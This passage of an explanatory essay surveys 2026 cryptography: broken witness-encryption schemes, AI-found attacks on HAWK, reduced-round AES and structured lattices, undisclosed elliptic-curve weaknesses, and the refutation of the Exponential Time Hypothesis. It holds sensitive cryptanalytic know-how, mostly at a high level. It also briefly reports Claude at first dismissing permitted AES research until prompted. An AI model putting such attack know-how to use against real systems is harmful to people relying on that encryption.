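But the real errors, e·K, are not fresh. In *Simple and General Counterexamples to Evasive LWE*, Jain, Mathialagan and colleagues rule out "all variants" of the private-coin assumption with a simple zeroizing attack, the same kind that broke the first multilinear maps. One artificial choice of P is enough to disprove the general assumption, and Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Witness Encryption via Prime-Order Generic Groups*, point out that the counterexamples do not break the witness-encryption schemes that used it. Diamond iO is in a similar position. Its June 2026 version still lists private-coin evasive LWE, so its proof now needs a narrower form of the assumption that the counterexamples do not refute.

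Such assumptions are also hard to test. For ordinary LWE, someone can publish a challenge and check whether an attacker has solved it. Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh (2026), in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions*, note that evasive LWE has no such efficient test, because it covers every possible way of choosing the matrices and the accompanying information. A long period without a successful attack is therefore weaker evidence for evasive LWE than for ordinary LWE.

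Several other lattice obfuscators relied on new forms of circular security. A scheme has circular security if it stays safe when someone publishes an encryption of its own key, as bootstrapping requires. The obfuscators needed this to hold even when users also received some information about the encryption's randomness. In 2021 Sam Hopkins, Aayush Jain and Huijia Lin found counterexamples to two such assumptions. The counterexamples relied on choosing an unusual circuit for a given function, and they did not break the obfuscators themselves. A later proposal tried to rule out such choices with a fully specified assumption called subspace flooding. Jain, Lin and colleagues broke that assumption with a polynomial-time attack, described in *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalysis of the Subspace Flooding Assumption for Post-Quantum iO*.

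Researchers keep trying lattices because a large quantum computer would break the pairing assumption in the conservative family. At a workshop in July 2026, the cryptographer Yuval Ishai said "the jury's still out" on obfuscation that resists quantum attacks, although he was fairly confident that it exists. *A Decade in Cryptography Research* (lakshmic5, 2026) also reports that Sahai urged colleagues there to be more open to new hardness assumptions. The past few years suggest that many of the new assumptions will be wrong.

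### The attacks of 2026

The clearest breaks in 2026 were against witness encryption, in which the solution to a puzzle serves as the key. Any iO scheme can be used to build witness encryption, by obfuscating a program that prints the message when given a solution. Designers have also tried to build witness encryption directly, hoping to make it more efficient.

One witness encryption scheme from 2020 used affine determinant programs, which calculate an answer from whether a matrix built from the input bits has determinant zero. Yao, Chen and Yu broke an obfuscator from the same framework, but their attack did not apply to the witness encryption scheme. *Implementable Witness Encryption from Arithmetic Affine Determinant Programs* (Soukhanov, Rebenko and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a version designed to be efficient enough to implement. Neither witness encryption scheme had a proof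 that breaking it was as hard as solving a known problem.

Six months later, three of the newer scheme's designers helped to break both schemes in *Breaking ADP-Based Witness Encryption* (El Gebali, Rebenko and colleagues, 2026). The attacks use commutators, which are differences of the form XY − YX for two matrices X and Y. When the circuit behind the puzzle is sparse, commutators of the public matrices have unexpectedly low rank, which means that many of their rows are combinations of a few others. An attacker can then use elementary linear algebra to recover the message from these commutators without a solution to the puzzle. The team confirmed the attacks in practice. This is a serious failure because sparse circuits are the natural case for both schemes.

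*Cryptanalysis of a Candidate Witness Encryption Scheme for Affine Determinant Programs* (Jo, 2026), submitted on the same day in August, describes another attack on the 2020 scheme. The attack covers a large class of puzzles that ask which numbers from a list add up to a given total. When no selection adds up to the total, the message should be impossible to read, but the attack recovers it in polynomial time. Soukhanov has since proposed a repair to the newer scheme, again without a proof.

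A published security proof can be wrong. Tse, Vanjani and Vesely (2026), in *Praxis*, describe a pairing-based witness-encryption scheme that came with a security proof, although anyone could calculate its key from the public puzzle and the ciphertext.

### Did AI find the attacks?

There is little evidence that AI found the attack. Jo added a disclosure about the use of AI to the paper on 19 August, but that does not show that AI found the attack, and Jo credits the commutator technique to Soukhanov. The older attacks on multilinear maps and circular security predate AI systems that could do this kind of research.

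AI's role in building a new scheme is much better documented. Hair and Sahai had tried for several months to construct witness encryption from problems about codes and lattices, without success. They then asked OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, whether they could use MinRank, the problem of finding a low-rank matrix in a given collection. Codex replied that it had found no direct way to use MinRank, but that a variant would work. It supplied all the major proof ideas and a draft of the paper, which Hair and Sahai revised.

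In this scheme, the puzzle becomes a set of linear tests on a matrix. A solution gives a rank-one matrix that passes the tests, but if the puzzle has no solution, every nonzero matrix that passes has a higher rank. The ciphertext contains secret small integers, and how many of them a user must guess at once depends on the rank. Someone with a solution has to guess only one, which is easy.

Two months later, Tse and colleagues turned this idea into Praxis, which is far more efficient. At a security level of 100 bits, it draws each secret integer from a range of about 2^50 values. Someone who has a solution can search in about 2^29 steps, which a laptop can finish in seconds. An attacker without one effectively has to guess four integers at once, which takes about 2^100 steps with a generic search. The ciphertext is 7.88 GiB, compared with more than 10^11 GiB for one of Hair and Sahai's designs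 at the same security level. Tse and colleagues also checked their main proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, which should prevent the kind of mistake that ruined the earlier pairing scheme.

Praxis hides a message rather than a program, but witness encryption and LWE together give a limited obfuscator, which hides the differences between programs that reject every input. That is enough for the three doors, so an efficient reader could not tell whether door C ever opens. This obfuscator would need much more computation than Praxis because it has to decrypt inside another layer of encryption. It also would not hide the workings of an ordinary program.

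The Lean proofs also have limits. They assume that a lattice problem is hard, and they treat the elliptic curve as a generic group, meaning that an attacker can add and pair encoded numbers but can't exploit any other feature of the curve. They therefore don't rule out a new attack on the curve itself. According to Torpey (2026), in *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws*, the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 without giving details probably concern elliptic curves.

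## Has AI weakened the mathematics that encryption relies on?

In 2026, AI models found faster attacks on a proposed signature scheme, on shortened versions of several ciphers, and on lattice problems behind new encryption standards. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today, but did not say what the weaknesses were. Nobody is publicly known to have used any of these attacks to read a hidden program. Whether such an attack could reveal a program depends on the mathematics used to hide it.

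A symmetric cipher such as AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. In public-key cryptography, each user has a private key and a matching public key that anyone may know. Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) compares designing a symmetric cipher to dragging a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement, because the designer piles up quick, messy operations until nobody can untangle them. A public-key scheme needs a mathematical problem with enough structure to give the private key's owner a shortcut, and people have found only a handful of these. Green thinks too few people have studied them to be sure that no good attacks remain, so AI could make real progress on them.

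### The attack on HAWK

Green was responding to two results that Anthropic published in July 2026 from its model Claude Mythos Preview. The more serious was an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let people check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, for signatures that could withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review.

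HAWK's security relies on a puzzle about grids. The points in a plane with whole-number coordinates form a grid. The arrows (2, 1) and (1, 1) generate it, because adding and subtracting copies of them reaches every point. If someone keeps the arrows' coordinates secret and publishes only their lengths and the angle between them, the puzzle is to find whole-number coordinates that fit. In a plane, anyone could do this by trying small numbers, but it should be very hard in HAWK-256, the smallest version, where the grid has 512 dimensions.

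The attack uses a symmetry of the grid, a rotation or reflection that moves every grid point onto a grid point. For example, a reflection that swaps two axes leaves the diagonal between them in place, so anyone who knows the reflection learns something about where the axes are. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a suitable symmetry efficiently would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice until Mythos did.

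The expected number of steps needed to recover a HAWK-256 key dropped from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. According to Green, the attack takes a few hours to run. But HAWK-256 is a deliberately weak version that the designers published as a challenge, and the attack is still impractical against larger keys. The number of steps still grows exponentially with key size, so doubling the key size would restore the lost security. Doing so would remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive, and Green thinks NIST is now very unlikely to standardise HAWK.

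Anthropic says that finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. A team of agents read the published research, worked on the mathematics and ran experiments. One agent dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The person supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Green is most concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The agents combined known tools more thoroughly than people had, and the same approach may expose flaws in other newer schemes.

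### Why AES still stands

The second July result was the attack on AES with fewer rounds. AES-128 encrypts a 16-byte block with ten rounds of nearly the same scrambling operation. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos made the best attack on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster.

Like the attack on double encryption that Diffie and Hellman published, this one looks for matches in a huge table calculated in advance. One stage of the previous attack had to try 256 possible values. Mythos devised a fingerprint that stays the same whichever value is correct, so the attacker no longer has to try them all. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but other savings made up for this.

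The attack still needs about 2^89 operations, and the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing. A machine that encrypted a trillion blocks a second would take more than a trillion years to do that. Someone who finds an encrypted program can't get the key's owner to encrypt anything. They have only the ciphertext, which for a one-gigabyte program is about 2^26 blocks, and perhaps a few bytes of the original program they can guess, such as a standard header.

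Even with an 800-fold speed-up against full AES-128, trying every key at 10^18 keys a second would take nearly 14 billion years instead of eleven trillion. To read code encrypted with AES-128, an AI would need a different kind of attack that worked on all ten rounds and needed little more than the ciphertext.

Mythos made more dramatic progress on two other ciphers, again with far fewer rounds than people use in practice.

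| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Previous best attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 200 to 800 times slower | 2^105 chosen blocks, 2^89 operations |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^98 pairs of blocks, 2^86 operations | Under 2^30 blocks, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | Over 2^70 pairs of blocks, 2^90 decryptions | Practical to run |

The LEA result shows why a cipher's security margin shouldn't be judged only by the best attack people have found. An attack on 13 rounds went from infeasible to something an ordinary computer can finish in a morning. But LEA has eleven more rounds, and each additional round usually makes an attack much harder. Anthropic also reports improvements of less than tenfold to attacks on the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1.

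People contributed very little to the AES attack. Claude at first insisted that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". An Anthropic researcher told it to look for new ideas, and later sent three more short messages when it turned to simple attacks or other ciphers. The main idea came three days later. Claude generated about a billion tokens in all, and this result also cost about $100,000.

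Checking the work took much longer. Two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the AES attack was correct, because nobody can run an attack that takes 2^89 operations. Green isn't sure how much of the calculated speed-up is real. The HAWK and LEA attacks are much easier to check, because anyone can choose a random key and see whether the attack recovers it.

Anthropic worked with researchers at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, which lets others test language models for this ability on many ciphers. Anthropic plans to use it to track the models' progress. The company says that a year before the July results, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

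### The lattice result

In November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice problems, including learning with errors (LWE). Many post-quantum schemes, which should withstand quantum computers, rely on these problems. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, but nobody has built one.

LWE comes in unstructured and structured versions. The unstructured version uses a matrix of random numbers. In a structured one, the first row determines the others:

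```
unstructured            structured
17  52  88   3           17   52   88    3
41   9  60  75           -3   17   52   88
94  26  13  58          -88   -3   17   52
 7  81  35  20          -52  -88   -3   17
```

In a structured block, each row after the first is the row above shifted one place to the right, and the number that drops off the end returns at the front with its sign changed. The smallest version of ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for agreeing on a key, arranges four such blocks, each with 256 rows and columns, in a square. The pattern means the whole matrix can be described with 1,024 numbers instead of 262,144, but it also gives an attacker something to exploit.

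Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits it. For a fixed number of blocks, the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that its cost grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of a block. Leaving out constants, the difference from exponential growth looks like this:

| Block size n | n^(log n) | 2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
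| 65,536 | 2^256 | 2^65,536 |

The first row's figure of 2^64 steps, which is within reach of a large computing project, leaves out constants in the exponent. Multiplying the exponent by 16 would turn 2^64 into 2^1,024, and the exponent also grows with the number of blocks. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the independent Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need vastly less work, and even they are far beyond practical reach.

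The new algorithm's advantage appears as n grows, but the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards keep n at 256 and add more blocks to increase security.

Anthropic found no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no faster attack on any mainstream lattice scheme using ordinary computers. (Separate attacks that run on ordinary computers use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.) Some of the other findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are safe. It expects the attack on structured lattices to improve soon, although nobody knows whether it will ever require less computation than existing attacks on the standards. CIRG recommends that users choose the highest security level they can support and combine schemes based on different mathematics.

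### The undisclosed weaknesses

Two days after the lattice papers came out, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but named neither the companies nor the systems. The NSA and two other US agencies also said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", in a statement quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026). In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies supported the call to move quickly.

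On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. According to the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), their researchers found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in faulty software, and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

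The companies have not said which algorithms are affected, how the attacks work, exactly when they found them or how much an attack would cost. The proposed remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards, which replace public-key systems and leave AES in use, so the problem is almost certainly in public-key cryptography. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has not seen the discovery but says it understands that there has been a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026).

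According to Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, the *New York Times* reported on 7 December that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography. The newspaper's sources said that the weakness can be exploited without a quantum computer but affects only a "weaker version" of this cryptography. They also said that Anthropic had known about it since at least October and that OpenAI replicated it in November. The word "replicated" does not quite fit the companies' account of separate discoveries.

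Some cryptographers had already suspected a weakness in elliptic curves. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) examined the NSA's list of algorithms that organisations should look for in their systems. The list includes every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521, when used for key exchange or for the signature method ECDSA. It doesn't include RSA. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves, including the very common P-256, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

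Curve size matters because the number of steps in the best published attack on a well-chosen curve is roughly the square root of the number of points on the curve. That is 2^128 steps for P-256, a 256-bit curve, and 2^192 for P-384. If a new attack needed only the fourth root, those figures would fall to 2^64 and 2^96. At 10^18 steps a second, breaking P-256 would take 18 seconds and breaking P-384 about 2,500 years. No published evidence suggests that the real attack works like this, but the example shows how one discovery could break P-256 and leave P-384 usable for a while.

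Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced that the list is evidence of a new attack. The NSA's earlier guidance already required P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the agency would probably have named the same algorithms anyway. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each family, so leaving one out does not mean that it is insecure.

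The list alone is therefore weak evidence, but other signs point the same way. On 3 December Google announced, without mentioning the discoveries, that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. The internet company Cloudflare moved its deadline for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. A weakness in 256-bit curves is the most likely explanation, while a weakness in RSA is more doubtful.

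It is unclear how practical the attack is. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports experts' view that there is no evidence AI has cracked modern encryption. Valsorda suggests that "immediate and widespread" could describe an attack that is barely practical and that few organisations can afford. This fits an Axios report, summarised in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), that the AI companies have not broken encryption but told the government they plausibly could with enough computing power.

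### What kind of break would expose hidden code?

A symmetric cipher protects a packed program or an encrypted payload such as the one in Gauss, so a faster attack on elliptic curves or lattices doesn't help anyone read it. An attacker would need to get or guess the key, or find a practical attack on the full cipher, which nobody has come close to finding for AES.

However, people often use public-key cryptography to deliver that key, which is a more immediate danger. Suppose a company sends an encrypted program to a rented server after agreeing on the key with it using a 256-bit curve. Someone who recorded the exchange could wait for an attack on the curve, calculate the key and decrypt the program, even if the cipher was AES. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for later use. Moving to post-quantum cryptography protects future deliveries but not recordings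 of past ones.

Intel's enclaves have a further problem because they sign their attestations using P-256. Chuang and colleagues forged attestations using physical access to the hardware, but an attacker who could calculate a signing key from the matching public key could forge them without that access.

The leading constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) use pairings on elliptic curves. The NSA's list includes pairing-based cryptography, but Valsorda sees this as another sign of a problem with 256-bit curves, because most pairing schemes use groups of about that size. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) leaves the effect on pairings open because no public paper describes the weakness.

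The weakness's effect on iO would depend on how general the attack is. If it exploits a peculiarity of P-256, such as the prime number used to define it, the curves used for pairings may be unaffected. If it works on every curve but still takes something like 2^(λ^c) steps for a security parameter λ and some constant c above 0, designers can use larger curves. This would make the obfuscators even slower, but nobody uses them yet, so no existing program would be exposed. A polynomial or quasi-polynomial attack would be much worse, because the security proof would fail for curves of any size. The attacker could probably also calculate the secret keys from the public ones and decrypt the hidden program.

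Praxis, the pairing-based witness encryption scheme, has a smaller security margin, because its 100-bit security level assumes that nobody can exploit the curve itself. Increasing the parameter sizes later would not protect messages already published.

Lattice obfuscators such as Diamond iO face a different threat. iO proofs need problems with subexponential hardness, and Anthropic's quasi-polynomial algorithm shows that problems on at least certain structured lattices are not that hard for a large quantum computer. The algorithm is far too slow to be practical at the sizes people use, but a designer who wants iO to withstand quantum computers should still no longer base the proof on those problems. The designer can use unstructured lattices instead, but they need much larger matrices.

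The lattice result may matter sooner for programs that a server runs under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). Practical FHE schemes mostly use structured lattices, often with a single block whose size is in the tens of thousands, whereas ML-KEM uses several blocks of size 256. The single large block is closer to the case where the new algorithm has the greatest advantage. CIRG's resource estimate covers only the NIST standards, so it gives little indication of how large the advantage would be for FHE. An attack would need a large quantum computer, but someone could keep a copy of the encrypted program until one exists.

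### Whether to keep looking

Axios reports that the Trump administration asked the AI companies to pause this research after they reported their progress. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* that Reuters has confirmed a pause at all three leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had already told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to a report in *The Information* that int08h quotes. The NSA denies that it is slowing down technology. Reuters reports that it is considering further restrictions, including security clearances for the companies' employees.

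Shafi Goldwasser, who explained with Guy Rothblum why iO is the best possible obfuscation, opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that the foundations of digital security are not crumbling and that AI could help find the limits of what attackers can do. She says companies should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, but that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay within a few laboratories or one country. She co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, also says it would be unwise to tell AI labs to stop, and doubts that it would work.

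Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument with approval in their joint statement, one day before Axios reported the request to pause. There are good reasons for some delay, since attackers could use a published attack on elliptic curves at once, while replacing the curves across the internet will take years.

But a pause also makes it harder to judge whether hidden code is safe, since the main evidence for a hardness assumption is failed attempts to refute it. If the most capable models stop trying, or their owners keep the results secret, a year without a published break will be much weaker evidence of security than it used to be. CIRG has asked the companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. The companies could publish much of this without explaining how to carry out an attack.

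## Does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis make hidden code readable?

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which set a limit on how fast any method could solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. Anyone can turn the search for a cipher's key into such a puzzle, so a fast enough method would decrypt hidden code, but the new methods are far too slow.

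### A key as the solution to a formula

The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. This formula has three variables and three clauses:

```
(x or not z) and (y or not z) and (z or not x or not y)
```

At least one option in every clause must hold. The first two clauses require x and y to be true whenever z is, and the third requires z to be true whenever x and y both are. Four of the eight settings satisfy the formula, and in all four z equals x AND y, so the three clauses describe an AND gate.

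A cipher is a large circuit of such gates. An attacker who knows some text and its encryption can write clauses for every gate, add clauses that fix the known bits, and look for a setting that satisfies them all. That setting includes a key that turns the known text into its known encryption. Each clause needs at most three options, and this restricted form of the problem is called 3-SAT.

There are 2^n ways to set n variables, but an algorithm doesn't have to try them all. Cook mentions one from 1985 that takes about 1.618^n steps, which for 100 variables is 8 × 10^20 instead of 10^30. Later algorithms reduced the base further. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the base can't get arbitrarily close to 1. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis, as stated in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), is that for some constant ε above 0,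 no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in O(2^(εn)) steps, where O allows for a constant factor.

### What the two companies proved

OpenAI published its model's refutation on October 26, 2026. The algorithm counts all the solutions of a formula whose clauses have at most k options, for any fixed k, in time

2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below εn for every ε above 0. Counting the solutions also shows whether there are any.

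OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, explains that log log n is squared in the Lean version, which also guarantees that the algorithm needs only polynomial memory. Szeider checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result.

OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand and check the proof, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Impagliazzo found the first version impossible to read, so the group prepared a clearer one before publication. They plan to write a proof that people can follow completely.

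Anthropic published its proof about six hours after OpenAI, according to 菅野's timeline in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal Claude model with the discovery. The algorithm also counts solutions. Brunner and colleagues give the same bound for both companies' results. Anthropic's Lean proof is about 152,000 lines long.

### Counting without searching

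The algorithm starts by treating each clause as a table, with a 1 for every setting that satisfies it and a 0 for every other setting. For the AND gate, multiplying the three entries for a given x, y and z gives 1 if the setting satisfies the whole formula and 0 otherwise. Adding these products for all eight settings gives 4, the number of solutions. A formula with n variables has 2^n products to add, and the algorithm has to find their sum without calculating them one by one.

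Cook quotes a summary of a simplified version of OpenAI's proof by Shiva Kintali. This version has four main ingredients. Sparsification replaces the formula with a collection of formulas with relatively few clauses. A second step limits how many clauses each variable appears in. Both techniques are older, so the new saving must come from the other two, which Kintali calls spectral replacement and rational interpolation. Interpolation generally means working out a function's value at one point from its values at others.

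Anthropic's algorithm also calculates a sum over linked tables, and neither algorithm relies on better guesses at a solution. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) explains that the algorithm reduces the whole counting problem to a network in which every two tables share a string of bits.

### Where the saving starts

If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore constants, OpenAI's exponent equals n when n is 65,536, so the algorithm saves nothing. The exponent falls to three-quarters of n when n is 2^64 and to half of n at 2^256, which is within a factor of about a thousand of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

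The constants make this much worse. Szeider used the paper's parameters to calculate the input size below which the algorithm is an exhaustive search. The version in the main text tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A version in the appendix, which achieves the stated bound, also tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 (a 39,457-digit number) variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* finds that a family of variants of Anthropic's approach would gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

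These thresholds apply to particular algorithms, and someone may find a better algorithm. But the size of the formula is also an obstacle for an attacker. Suppose a cipher with a 128-bit key needs 30,000 gates, and the formula has one variable per gate. Trying every key takes 2^128 steps, while trying every assignment of the formula's variables would take 2^30,000. A general SAT algorithm would have to cut that exponent by more than 99.5% to match trying every key.

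*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the new algorithms don't give subexponential time for network problems of size n if the formula needs about n log n variables. Likewise, they don't give a subexponential attack on a cipher that needs about n log n gates for an n-bit key.

ETH never guaranteed that any cipher was safe, because it concerned only the worst case, and ciphers need typical cases to be hard. Ciphers are safe from the new method because it is so slow. The difference between worst and average cases doesn't protect them, since an algorithm that works on every formula also works on those that come from ciphers.

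### How much room iO has

The new result bears more directly on indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which relies in part on Goldreich's simple generator. In this generator, five bits of a secret seed determine each output bit. For a known output bit, 16 of the 32 possible settings of those five bits are wrong, and an attacker can rule out each wrong setting with one clause on the five bits. Finding an n-bit seed then becomes solving a formula with exactly n variables, with no extra variables for gates. The OpenAI algorithm can therefore recover the seed in subexponential time, at least for astronomically long seeds.

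This doesn't invalidate the security proof for iO, which requires only that attacks take more than about 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c above 0. The table compares exponents, again using base-2 logarithms and omitting constants. It uses n/√log n, which is slightly smaller than the exponent OpenAI proved and so favours the attacker.

| n | n/√log n | n^0.9 | n^0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | 2^14 | 2^14.4 | 2^8 |
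| 2^64 | 2^61 | 2^57.6 | 2^32 |
| 2^256 | 2^252 | 2^230.4 | 2^128 |

For large enough n, an attack with the exponent in the second column takes more than 2^(n^c) steps for every c below 1, such as 0.9. The new algorithm therefore does not refute a designer's assumption that the generator resists attacks of 2^(n^0.5) steps.

Brunner and colleagues show that much of the theory built on ETH still holds for the same reason. They recommend replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, nine years before ETH. This hypothesis rules out algorithms that take 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on formulas of length L, for any constant ε above 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it, and most of the lower bounds derived from ETH still hold under it, with a slightly smaller exponent.

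A much larger improvement would break iO. If an algorithm solved SAT in fewer than 2^(L^c) steps for every c above 0, attackers could write any of the problems iO relies on as a formula and solve it too quickly for the security proof to hold. Reaching that speed from an exponent of n/√log n would take far more than better constants.

### Attacks built on the same method

Researchers quickly applied the counting method to the problems used in public-key cryptography. Within a day of the announcements, Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)*, used it to factor an n-bit number in at most a constant times 2^(n/k) steps, for any fixed k. This is the fastest proven method that makes no random choices, but it adds no new threat to RSA because the number field sieve is already far faster, with an exponent that grows roughly as the cube root of n.

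*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026) describes an attack on structured lattices. The document is on the cryptographer Nigel Smart's website, and its listed author is ChatGPT, "with a lot of prompting from Nigel Paul Smart". The basic version of the attack applies to learning with errors (LWE) when the matrix is a single structured block, the secret consists of n bits, the numbers wrap around at a power of two, and each error is equally likely to take any of W consecutive values. The attack is conditional on a theorem about sums over linked tables, which comes from preprints on ETH and elliptic curves.

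The attacker keeps only the last few binary digits of each number. If W is 8, five digits are enough, because the chance that a wrong secret also fits the shortened equations is at most 2^−n. The attacker then describes the equations as a network of tables joined by about 5n links, up to a constant factor. The assumed theorem gives a running time of

2^(O(5n / √log(5n)))

If we ignore the constant, this is faster than trying all 2^n secrets only when log(5n) exceeds 25, which means n must be above about 6.7 million. That is far larger than the blocks in ML-KEM or in practical fully homomorphic encryption, and existing lattice attacks are already much faster than trying every secret. Larger errors require more digits, which raises the threshold. The document doesn't give a size at which the attack would become useful, because the underlying algorithms have "astronomical" cutoffs. It extends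 the method to other kinds of secret and error only under further assumptions.

Slightly subexponential attacks on LWE predate the refutation of ETH. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, September 2026) gives one for unstructured matrices that takes about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. The attack works only when the errors are very small or the numbers in the equations are unusually large.

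The elliptic-curve preprint that Smart's document relies on is probably the one that Akshima, Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum released at the end of October. kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, reports that their algorithm finds a private key on a curve over b-bit numbers in an expected time of

2^(O(b / (log b)^(1/4)))

Ignoring its constant, this formula gives about 2^152 steps for P-256, compared with 2^128 for the older general attack. The new algorithm would need fewer steps only when b exceeds 65,536, which is far larger than for any curve in use.

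According to 菅野, the Bochum algorithm makes random choices and relies on OpenAI's counting method. A preprint by Kaarelson does something similar with Anthropic's method. On November 24, Liu, Zhang and Ren added an algorithm that makes no random choices and assumes a construction from OpenAI's proof. 菅野 worked through that algorithm for P-256 and found that one step alone, which tries many combinations, takes much more work than the entire older attack.

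kjfriedo suggests that these results might explain the reports of a weakness in P-256. That seems unlikely unless someone has improved them enormously, because they offer no advantage at 256 bits. They also leave iO's pairing assumption with plenty of room. A pairing already lets an attacker move the problem from the curve to a different kind of number system, where cryptographers have long known much faster subexponential attacks.

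### What a long-held assumption is worth

Hundreds of papers relied on ETH, which may have lasted 27 years partly because few people tried seriously to refute it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood makes a similar point about another conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved. She thinks people made little progress on it because they believed it was true, and that the experts who gathered to understand the AI's answer would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one.

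How much work has gone into attacking an assumption is therefore better evidence than its age. Green (2026), in *Measuring Cryptanalytic Effort*, had AI models estimate this work from about sixteen thousand candidate papers. The models identified roughly 3,240 people who had published attacks or related analysis on the main public-key problems. Lattices had received about 1.7 times as much attention as elliptic curves, although elliptic curves are older and were ahead until recently. The estimates are rough and cover only public research, but they suggest that a few thousand people, most of them working part-time, have done nearly all the testing.

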